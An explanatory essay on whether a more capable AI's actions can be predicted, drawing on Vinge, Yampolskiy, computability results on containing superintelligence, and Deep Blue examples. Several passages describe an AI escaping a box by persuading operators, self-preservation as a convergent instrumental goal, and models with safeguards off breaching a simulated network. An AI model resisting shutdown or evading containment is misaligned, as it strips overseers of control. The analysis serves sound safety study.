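# Can general principles of cognition predict what a more capable AI system will do?

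## What it means to predict a more capable system

Predicting a more capable system means forecasting something about a system that is better than the predictor at the task. The usual example is a chess novice playing a strong chess program. The novice knows before the game starts that the program will win, but does not know which piece it will move on its third turn or when the novice's position will become hopeless, and would probably not notice when it did.

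The people who write such programs are in much the same position. IBM's program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in 1997, and modern programs play much better chess with far less computing power, according to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up foreseeing its individual moves to build a superhuman player. They still knew that it would try to win and what criterion it used to choose its moves.

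Researchers disagree about how well general principles of cognition can predict what AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything will do. Some hold that a theory of intelligence would let people foresee what such a system will do, and so contain it. Others think that any principle general enough to cover every intelligent system is too abstract to predict what a particular one will do. Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a prediction. For example, a novice playing a game against an expert can predict the result very well but can hardly predict the expert's moves.

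### Five things one might predict

A forecast about a system can aim at any of these:

- *The exact action*, meaning the particular move, sentence or step that the system takes at a given moment. "Deep Blue will now play its knight to f3" is a forecast of this sort. It runs straight into Vinge's principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge: nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, since anyone who could would be able to act as well as it does.
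- *Probabilities over actions.* White has twenty legal moves at the start of a game, and a person who knows nothing about strategy can give each of them 5%. Arbital notes that such a forecast is certain to be well calibrated: exactly one of the twenty moves happens, so claims made at 5% come true one time in twenty. It also carries almost no information. A good player would put most of the weight on four or five moves, which says more and can turn out wrong.
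- *The kind of action*, a class of actions that one describes by what they achieve. The novice can guess that the program will take an undefended queen without knowing which piece will do the taking. Arbital has a stranger example, a giant alien machine of unknown purpose. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could infer that they carry electrical power efficiently from place to place, whatever the power is for. (That inference runs backwards, from a finished machine to the reasons behind it. A forecaster would run it forwards, and expect almost any large machine to need some way of moving energy around.)
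- *The outcome*, or the state of the game or the world at the end, whatever route led there. "The program will win" requires a view about the program's skill and about what it is steering towards. It requires no view about any single move.
- *An exclusion*, the claim that some action or result will not occur. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the case of a novice who cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board and who nonetheless knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

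A forecaster can have different kinds of reasons for ruling out an action. A chess program with no arm cannot knock over the board, whatever its goal. The expectation that it will not give its queen away for nothing depends on both its goal and its skill, and fails if the forecaster is wrong about either.

Anyone who could perfectly forecast every action and work out the consequences could also make the other four kinds of prediction. Those four help very little in forecasting the individual actions, because an enormous number of different games end in a win for the program. But people often don't need to know the moves. A parent who wonders whether a child can safely play against the program needs little more than the exclusion about the board.

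### Closed and rich domains

"More capable" means little unless the domain is specified. In Arbital's *Real-world domain*, a domain is a class of problems at which an AI program can be aimed, such as recognising faces, playing chess or driving a car. Each domain has its own characteristic options. Deep Blue was more capable than Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. A superintelligence would be far more capable than people in virtually every domain. Current AI systems fall between these two cases. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, calls their abilities "spiky" in NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, because they are already superhuman in much of mathematics but still fall short in parts of common sense.

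Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found AI systems more persuasive in conversation than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, although coached experts could tie an AI that had to answer at human speed and length. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Proof-checking software accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that Alpöge does not yet fully understand the proof and that no outsider had reported confirming that the code correctly states the Riemann hypothesis.

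How much a gap in capability matters for prediction depends on the domain. In noughts and crosses it barely matters. Nine squares, each blank or holding a nought or a cross, allow at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ arrangements, and most adults can learn to play perfectly. Yudkowsky observes that even a perfect machine can only draw against someone who does. The human may still fail to guess which of two equally good squares the machine will pick, but the choice doesn't affect the result. Noughts and crosses is a closed domain, meaning that people know the options and the best play.

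In the lecture *The Maths of Board Games*, Hart (2023) uses mathematical complexity, a measure of how big a game is, to explain why chess has grandmasters and noughts and crosses does not. Chess has 400 possible positions after one move by each side (twenty moves times twenty replies), and the number then grows too large for humans to work out the best play.

*Rich domain* gives two conditions for calling a domain rich relative to our own intelligence. The space of options must be too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and our knowledge of how the domain works must not let us easily set absolute bounds on what can happen or what someone could achieve. Chess on the board meets the first condition but largely fails the second. Nobody can find the best play, but the rules still let us exclude some outcomes firmly. For instance, no program, however strong, can deliver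 checkmate with a lone king. *Logical game* therefore does not call chess rich if the universe is imagined to contain only the board, the players and the rules. A looser definition requires only one of the two conditions, so it counts chess as rich because people cannot find the best play. The looser definition is more useful for questions about which exact actions a system will take, while the stricter one matters more for questions about which outcomes can be ruled out.

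Real chess games are played in rooms, which allows ways of winning that appear in no chess manual. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists several, such as annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, or switching the pieces while they look away. Driving is similar. An ordinary robotic driver deals with deer and burst tyres by steering and braking, but the article also describes a hypothetical one that runs a hedge fund and hires a human driver with the proceeds, an option that exists only when the domain is the whole world.

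A system does not need to be smarter than people to surprise them in a domain like this. *Rich domain* describes an evolutionary algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, which produced a clock circuit by forming its transistors into a radio. No one would call that algorithm more intelligent than an electrical engineer, but it searched among options that engineers don't usually consider. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar result with far more capable systems. Two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into a simulated computer network along routes that its designers had not intentionally put there, even though the designers knew what the models were trying to reach.

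*Strong uncontainability* gives arguments on both sides of whether people can rule anything out in a rich domain. Where people know the rules very well, as in chemistry, they seem entitled to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold by chemical means. The opposing argument is that people in the tenth century could not have set limits on what people would do in the twentieth, and it is not obvious why the present generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe. The chemistry example seems right, but it rules out only chemical means. Nuclear reactions do turn lead into gold, in minute amounts, so a forecaster who had said "no gold from lead" would have been wrong because of physics they had never heard of.

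### General cognitive principles and expected utility

A general cognitive principle is a claim meant to hold for any intelligent system, or for a very wide class of them, whatever the system is made of and whatever its goals are. A list of openings stored in one chess program is too specific to qualify. One candidate is the claim that agents choose the actions they expect to serve their goals. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls this consequentialism and treats it as a threshold that a system can cross in one domain or in many. Another candidate is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (what they pursue for its own sake) will share some of the means. A more empirical candidate comes from machine learning's scaling laws, which are fitted formulas in which a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as its size, training data and computing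 power grow. These formulas describe the model's error in predicting its data, not people's error in predicting what the model will do.

The claim about agents and their goals has a standard mathematical form. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent ranks higher, with the gaps between the numbers reflecting how much better one outcome is than another. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome $o$ is if it takes that action:

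$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

An agent maximises expected utility when it chooses as if it had added up the utilities of each action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and taken the action with the highest total. It need not do this calculation internally.

Suppose a chess player counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and must choose between two lines of play. The quiet line wins 10% of the time and draws the rest. The sharp line wins 50% of the time and loses the rest.

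$$EU(\text{quiet}) = 0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

$$EU(\text{sharp}) = 0.50 \times 1 + 0.50 \times 0 = 0.50$$

The player chooses the quiet line. Now suppose that only a win will take the player through to the next round, so a draw, like a loss, is worth 0. The quiet line's expected utility drops to 0.10, the sharp line's stays at 0.50, and the player chooses the sharp line instead. The player is equally rational in both cases and has the same beliefs about the board, so a forecaster who knows only that the player maximises expected utility cannot predict which line the player will choose. The player's own probabilities matter too. With the original utilities, the sharp line becomes better once the player thinks it wins more than 55% of the time.

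Even without those numbers, the principle supports forecasts that exclude some choices. Suppose a third line wins 5% of the time, draws 90% and loses 5%. It draws as often as the quiet line but wins less and loses more, so a maximiser that assigns these probabilities and prefers winning to losing will not choose it while the quiet line is available, whatever a draw is worth.

### Bostrom's three routes

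Predicting what a superintelligence will do would often be hard because we wouldn't know its goal. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that more or less any level of it could be combined with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If that is right, we can't infer a system's goal from its intelligence. Bostrom, a philosopher, still thinks prediction may be possible, and he describes three ways to do it.

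One way to predict what a more capable system will do relies on the competence of its designers. If they can make the system stably pursue a goal they set, a forecaster can predict that it will pursue that goal, and more resourcefully the more intelligent it is. A forecaster who knows something about who will build the system and what they want from it could make this prediction before the system exists.

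A more capable system might also be predictable because it inherits its motivations from a human. A finely detailed software copy of a particular person's brain might keep that person's motivations, and might keep some of them even after enhancement to superintelligence. Bostrom urges caution, because the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt those motivations.

The last route, convergent instrumental reasons, applies when the forecaster does not know the agent's final goal in detail. Some intermediate aims would help with many different final goals in many different situations. For example, an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Bostrom expects this route to become more useful as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent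 agent is more likely to recognise the reasons it has.

Design competence and inheritance, where they hold, make it possible to predict a system's final goal, or something close to it. If the system is capable enough to achieve that goal, it may also be possible to predict the outcome. Convergent reasons make it possible to predict kinds of action, but none of the three is enough to predict an exact action.

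### Two senses of "contain"

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. "Contain" here refers to people's knowledge of the agent. More commonly, containing a system means limiting its effects, as engineers try to do when they run a program on an isolated machine and restrict what it can send out. AI researchers often call this arrangement a box.

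A system's effects can stay within limits even when people can't contain it cognitively, and vice versa. The novice cannot cognitively contain the chess program on the board, but the program's effects stay within limits because it can only output moves. Someone who writes a computer worm may understand every line of it and still be unable to recall it.

Limits on a system's effects usually depend on someone's beliefs about its options. People who restrict a system to a text channel, for example, assume that text alone cannot do much harm. Arbital suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might talk its way out of a box despite restricted channels, and counts human psychology among the rich domains. On that view, the operator reading the screen is part of the domain, and the box is only as secure as someone's understanding of what could persuade the operator. A physical limit that doesn't depend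 on such understanding, like the chess program's lack of an arm, would not have this weakness. But a system that can affect the world only in ways its operators fully understand may be of limited use to them.

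## Why a smarter agent's exact actions are hard to predict

### Vinge's principle

Vernor Vinge compared a writer imagining a greater intelligence to a dog trying to predict television, which he thought a bright person like Mark Twain could do. His account appears in *Vinge law*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI. Early in his career, Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists had artificially raised. He never wrote the natural sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment, but he once sent a similar story to the magazine editor John Campbell, whose rejection letter began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise.

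Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, turned this into a rule that authors can't write characters much smarter than themselves, because an author who really knew how such a character would think would be that smart too. Vinge's principle applies the same reasoning to real agents. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play, so it covers chess but not noughts and crosses. Arbital also notes that Deep Blue's programmers lost the ability to predict its exact moves only "without machine aid".

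The science-fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. The character then seems much quicker than the author, although the author had to come up with every idea the character has. Similarly, a slow predictor with plenty of time can work out what a faster machine will do, which complicates the attempt to turn Vinge's principle into a theorem.

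### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made that attempt. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even someone who knows its final goals. The proof takes up one short paragraph. With its steps separated, it runs:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
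2. Anyone who can accurately predict its decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as it is.
4. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. The person in step 1 would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts step 4. So no such person exists.

Prediction implies equal skill only if the person in step 1 can predict what the system would do in every situation it might face. Predicting its decisions in a single game isn't enough. A chess program that makes no random choices and doesn't learn will usually repeat a game if its opponent repeats the same moves, so a novice with a record of the earlier game could predict every reply and still be very bad at chess.

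But if that is what step 1 means, the proof shows only that nobody can predict *all* of the system's decisions. It doesn't rule out someone predicting nineteen out of twenty. If that person had a 95% chance of predicting each of forty moves, with independent errors, they would get the whole game right only about 13% of the time ($0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$). They might not play well either, since the two moves they typically get wrong could be the two that win the game. So predicting most decisions doesn't produce the contradiction that the proof needs.

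Step 3 also has a problem with predictors who use tools as well as their own intelligence. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue and the hardware to run it can find out its moves by giving the copy the same positions. Owning the copy doesn't make that person as smart as Deep Blue. It seems right to say that the real predictor is the person and the copy together, and that this pair does play as well as Deep Blue, but that doesn't show that the person can't forecast the moves.

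A reader's comment on Arbital's article points out that even the copy is unnecessary, because a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second. For a move that took it three minutes, a person who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than 1,100 years. The commenter concludes that Vinge's principle depends on what we mean by intelligence. If speed doesn't count, Deep Blue was never smarter than a patient person with a pencil. Counting speed is the useful choice, since people usually want a forecast before the action happens, but the principle then holds only for predictors who are short of time.

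Running a copy is still a practical way to forecast, and developers do something like it whenever they test a system before release. It has two drawbacks that the chess case obscures. First, the forecaster must know what inputs the system will meet, which is easy on a chessboard but very hard when the input is the state of the world. Second, the copy is exactly as capable as the original. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about the second in an essay on whether people can predict advanced AI at all. They cite the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result which they read as showing that whatever controls a system must share its structure. A controller that shared the structure of a very capable AI might itself need to be controlled.

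Step 4 is true by definition, but it doesn't imply that a superintelligence will choose differently from a person every time. If one player takes a queen and the other can safely take back, almost everyone takes back, from beginners to Kasparov. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that he is too weak a player to distinguish Kasparov's skill from that of a lesser grandmaster. To guess either player's next move, he can only pick the move that looks best to him, so he makes the same guess for both. This guess will often be right in positions where weak and strong players agree, but he can't tell which positions are the exceptions. Kasparov might leave the queen alone because he has seen a forced checkmate that Yudkowsky hasn't.

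Yampolskiy accepts some of this. He writes that unpredictability does not rule out statistical prediction that beats random guessing, and only limits how well it can do. He also suggests a way to measure how unpredictable a system is, called Bayesian surprise, which is the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. If $h$ ranges over the observer's hypotheses and $d$ is the action observed, the usual formula is

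$$S = \sum_{h} P(h \mid d)\,\log_2 \frac{P(h \mid d)}{P(h)}$$

Suppose a novice thinks the program is equally likely to be after the king or the queen, then sees a move that makes the king 90% likely. The surprise is $0.9 \log_2 1.8 + 0.1 \log_2 0.2 \approx 0.53$ bits. A coin that the observer knows to be fair gives zero surprise however it lands, because no belief about the coin changes. This fits Yudkowsky's remark, which Yampolskiy quotes, that the unpredictability of intelligence is not like noise. Yampolskiy adds a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He gives no measurements for it, and it can't hold everywhere, since in noughts and crosses a much smarter opponent is hardly more surprising than a competent child.

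### The argument from computability

Another argument for unpredictability starts from the halting problem and doesn't depend on comparing intelligence. Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program will finish on any given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such procedure exists.

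Suppose someone has a procedure that correctly determines whether any program will halt on a given input. They could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would halt when run on its own text. The contrary program loops forever if the answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". If they run the contrary program on its own text, it does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. So the procedure is wrong about at least one program, and the same construction produces a counterexample to any other procedure.

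Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, which can be easy to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. The proof takes a program with the property and puts an arbitrary computation in front of it, so that the combined program does nothing visible until the computation finishes and then behaves like the original program. If a program that stays silent forever lacks the property, the combined program has it exactly when the computation halts. If a silent program has the property, the proof starts instead with a program that lacks it. In both cases, a procedure that could decide the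 property could also decide whether any computation halts, which is impossible.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the halting problem to show that no program can correctly decide in every case whether another program will harm humans. Suppose a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), could always tell whether program *R* will harm humans when it runs on input *D*. For any computation *T* and input *I*, one can write a program called HaltHarm that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then carries out a harmful act. HaltHarm harms people if and only if *T* halts on *I*, so running the checker on HaltHarm would reveal whether *T* halts. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

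*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more concrete example. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. The example is a program that searches through the even numbers for a counterexample and opens a safe only if it finds one, so it keeps the safe shut forever if and only if the conjecture is true. The program passed every test Pérez-Acle ran, from ten steps to a million. We learn very little from this, because watching a program can reveal that it opens the safe, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will.

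Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program could simulate any computation and has some harmful act available. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem, which is to block the program when it would do harm and let it run otherwise. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, explained in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that in practice an operator wouldn't know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain a harmful AI.

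The theorem is mathematically sound, but it only rules out a checker that works for every possible program. Jaime Sevilla and John Burden make this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. They point out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that, by a parallel argument, no procedure can decide for every program whether it will behave like a calculator, yet people still build reliable calculators.

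The busy beaver problem shows that a problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases. The problem is to find how much a simple idealised computer with a given number of internal states can write before it halts. No general method solves it for every number of states. One five-state machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting, and when Alfonseca and colleagues were writing, nobody had been able to prove that about 40 other five-state machines would run forever. An online collaboration settled the last of these in 2024 with methods for those machines, which was enough to solve the five-state case without a general method.

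Sevilla and Burden also respond to the extra assumption, arguing that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation in principle, and we don't usually call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

This reply looks weaker now than it did in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run their own code. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that the problem can arise even for one fixed agent, if it runs programs on a general-purpose computer. No procedure can then determine, for every input, whether the agent will run a program from some forbidden class. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that because language models with external memory can simulate any computation, anyone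 who claims that such a system is safe has to show that this ability doesn't matter.

Even when a system can run any program, whether it will cause harm is undecidable only if the harmful act depends on the result of an arbitrary computation. For example, a programmable machine with no network connection will not send an email, whatever program it runs.

Another option is to restrict the class of programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They propose building systems whose architecture guarantees alignment and ensures that the system always stops after finitely many steps. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions could help with superintelligence. They argue that such verification works for things like train scheduling, but that a machine meant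 to help with epidemics or climate change has to take in the state of the world and run unrestricted programs. They do not prove this, and whether restricted designs can be useful enough is partly an engineering question.

Real computers have finite memory and run for a finite time, and a time limit makes the problem solvable in principle. A checker that only has to say what a program will do in its first million steps can run it for a million steps. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always correct can't do much better than this. If it always finished well before the limit, a program could run the checker on itself and use the remaining time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. So on some programs the checker needs essentially the whole limit. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion for agents with bounded memory and running time. The safety question is then decidable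 but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

The most important reply in practice is that a checker can err on the side of refusal. The theorem rules out a checker that both blocks every harmful program and passes every harmless one. A checker that blocks everything lets no harm through, but it is useless. Pérez-Acle describes a gatekeeper between these extremes, with a checkable list that includes everything it must allow, excludes everything it must refuse, and may include or exclude anything else. Some harmless programs will still be blocked, because any rulebook that never approves a harmful program leaves out some harmless program about as long as the rulebook.

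These are also worst-case results. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it comes mostly from programs constructed to cause it. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of unverified programs every day without disaster, and that a checker allowed to make errors might have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. They doubt that this everyday experience carries over to superintelligence, which is reasonable because a superintelligence might act as an adversary and construct hard cases. But whether it would do so is outside the scope of computability theory.

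The computability argument also does not support Vinge's principle, because its limit applies whether the predictor is more or less intelligent than the system. HaltHarm is a two-line program with no intelligence, and a superintelligent checker would fail on it for the same reason a human checker does.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore look for an argument about a particular intelligent system rather than programs in general. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its deliberation for certain before it has deliberated. Suppose that a procedure simpler than a particular AI could predict with certainty whether that AI will do harm. The AI is capable enough to use any procedure simpler than itself, so it could use this one to learn the result of its deliberation in advance. That contradicts the assumption, so no such procedure exists.

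The conclusion depends mainly on this assumption, and they acknowledge that they have no argument for it from first principles. They also concede that it fails for probabilities, since a person can be fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it through. It can fail for certainty too, because someone about to choose between two dishes knows for certain that they won't choose a third that the restaurant doesn't have. The argument makes plausible only the narrower claim that when the result really depends on weighing the reasons, nobody can work it out without weighing them.

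### Computational irreducibility

Turing wrote in 1950 (quoted by Alfonseca and colleagues) that machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't done enough calculation to decide what to expect. The physicist Stephen Wolfram claims that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can predict their behavior in fewer steps than the systems themselves take.

Many systems can be predicted without working through every step. To find which day of the week comes 1,000 days after a Monday, you can divide 1,000 by seven and count forward the remainder, six days, to Sunday. Rule 110, one of the simple systems that Wolfram studied, is different. It consists of a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, a cell turns white if it and its two neighbours are all black, if all three are white, or if only the left neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns black.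 This system can carry out any computation that a computer can, and nobody knows a general shortcut for finding the colour of a given cell a million steps later.

If a system as simple as rule 110 has no shortcut, it would be surprising if the detailed workings of a very capable AI always had one. This is a reason to think that a forecaster who wants every detail will often have to run the system or something equally laborious. But it doesn't follow that a forecaster who wants less must do the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on the kind of system that Wolfram had used to make his case. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell that kept only part of the information, and looked for a new rule that would update the blocks correctly. If $F$ is the original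 rule, $P$ is the operation that summarises the blocks and $G$ is the new rule, the requirement is that

$$P\big(F^{N}(x)\big) = G\big(P(x)\big)$$

for every starting row $x$. In words, running the original system for $N$ steps and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and taking one step of the new rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such summaries for systems in all of Wolfram's classes, and in some cases the new rule was simple enough to predict easily. Rule 110 was one of these, according to *Prediction* (2010), which compares the situation to the air in an office. Nobody can follow the roughly $10^{25}$ molecules for more than a few collisions, but physics still works for people who ask only for approximate answers, such as the temperature of the room.

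A coarse question can still be hard to answer, though. Whether a program will ever halt is a yes-or-no question, yet it is undecidable. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* gives examples of undecidable systems that have some decidable coarse descriptions. Which descriptions are decidable depends on the system, so they may not answer the question a forecaster cares about. Temperature averages over so many molecules that no single one matters, but an AI system might do great harm with a single email. Whether it does harm would then depend on the details of what it writes.

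### How the limit depends on the gap

People who cite Vinge's principle often add that uncertainty about a system's actions increases with its capability, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does. Yampolskiy's proof can't show this increase, because it only distinguishes agents smarter than the predictor from agents that aren't.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to explain why a more intelligent agent's actions are harder to predict. An agent's actions depend on its situation, its world model (its internal representation of how its surroundings respond to what it does) and how it values the results. A more intelligent agent has a better world model. The essay argues that predicting the agent's actions requires capturing this model, which gets harder as the model improves. It argues that prediction becomes impossible once the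 agent is sufficiently more intelligent than the predictor, because a worse model would have to predict accurately what a better one contains.

The essay argues that a less intelligent predictor probably could not make up the difference by being simpler or faster. Its reasons are that training rewards speed and economy as well as accuracy, so the more intelligent agent will probably be efficient too, and that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people. This is a sensible guess about how AI systems will turn out, but it is not part of the proof.

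A bigger problem is that predicting an agent's choice requires only the parts of its world model that affect that choice, not the whole model. A navigation program may know the traffic on every street in a city, but if only one bridge crosses the river, someone who knows just that can predict that a route across the river will use it. More traffic data would improve the program's model without making that choice harder to predict. Greater skill can even make an agent easier to predict. If the predictor can see a checkmate in one move, a grandmaster will play it, while a beginner might play something else.

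An agent's actions therefore tend to become harder to predict as the gap in ability between it and the predictor grows. This tendency should be strongest in rich domains, where the predictor can't find the best action and the agent's extra knowledge keeps changing what the best action is. For example, when Yudkowsky guesses Kasparov's next move, he makes the same guess he would make for any other player. As the player improves, the guess stays the same, but the player's choices diverge from it in every position where better play requires something Yudkowsky hasn't thought of. In positions where the best move is obvious to both of them, the player's improvement doesn't make the move harder to predict.

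A predictor that can't run a copy of a smarter system, and has no more time than the system does, is seriously limited in forecasting its exact actions, whether the predictor is a person or an AI. According to Arbital, an agent that builds a successor smarter than itself, or rewrites its own code, therefore has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

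## Predicting the outcome without predicting the moves

A passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't tell whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but can still be confident of arriving. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky finds this odd because people usually think of prediction as working forward from the present, as astronomers do with the planets. The passenger can skip all the steps, and doesn't even need to know where the journey began, as long as they know that the friend wants to get to the airport, plans competently and knows the roads.

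Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the state of mind of an observer who can predict the outcome of a smarter agent's actions but not the actions themselves. As the agent becomes more capable, the observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final result.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the player facing it writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue draws its moves from those probabilities, so if the player gives a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

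Suppose that on every turn the observer assigns a total probability of 10% to moves that look bad, in case they are better than they look. RandomBlue draws its moves from these probabilities, so over 40 moves it will play about four that look bad. If the probabilities are well calibrated, Deep Blue will also play about four. But Deep Blue will play them in positions where they are good, while RandomBlue will play them at random, so most of its four will be mistakes.

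The observer should therefore draw opposite conclusions from a surprising move by Deep Blue and one by RandomBlue. Deep Blue chose its move because it estimated a higher chance of winning from that move than from any other. If the observer expected a different move, either that move was worse than it looked or the chosen one was better. The second explanation is usually the main one, because the chosen move had to beat all the alternatives, so the observer should expect to lose sooner. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably bad, so the observer should expect to win sooner.

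This comparison also shows that an agent can be hard to predict without being intelligent. RandomBlue is exactly as hard to predict from move to move as Deep Blue, but it plays much worse. The LessWrong post *more on predicting agents* suggests comparing two agents' intelligence by asking which can predict the other. A reader objected that, by that test, a random number generator would be smarter than anyone.

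A perfect reasoner could not make both of the observer's forecasts about the result. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each one conditional on the moves before it:

$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(m_t \mid m_1, \dots, m_{t-1})$$

The observer assigns the same probabilities to Deep Blue's and RandomBlue's moves in every position. If the observer also plays the same way against both, each game, and therefore a win for the machine, has the same probability in both cases. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would notice that this is inconsistent with expecting Deep Blue to do better. It could work out which moves win and give them more weight, which would make RandomBlue a strong player too. A person can't do this because there are too many games to add up. People forecast the result from Deep Blue's record and purpose instead, so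 their forecast doesn't have to agree with their guesses about its moves. Arbital attributes the mismatch to a lack of logical omniscience, meaning that people don't know everything that follows from their own beliefs.

This explanation depends on chess having no hidden information. Suppose a locksmith knows the combination of a safe with three dials, each numbered 0 to 9. An observer who doesn't know it gives each digit on each dial a 10% probability. Someone drawing digits from those probabilities would open the safe one time in 1,000, while the locksmith would open it every time. Even an observer who reasoned perfectly would make different forecasts for the locksmith and the person drawing digits, because the locksmith knows the combination and the observer doesn't. The drive to the airport is more like the safe than like chess, since the friend knows the city and the passenger doesn't.

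Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that this kind of prediction was special to intelligence. One pointed out that nobody can calculate the path of a pinball, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that you could work out that the ball would reach the bottom just from the probability of every bounce. To predict that Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to win as well as the probability of each move.

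The thermostat is a better counterexample. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader who raised it saw nothing mysterious in this, because any control system varies its actions to keep the result the same. That seems right, and it means that forecasting an outcome depends on the system's ability to correct for whatever happens and doesn't require it to be very intelligent. The forecast would fail on a night too cold for the heater to keep the room at 20°C.

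### How much easier the result is to predict

Chess players' Elo ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. A player's rating is an estimate of strength based on past results. If players $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

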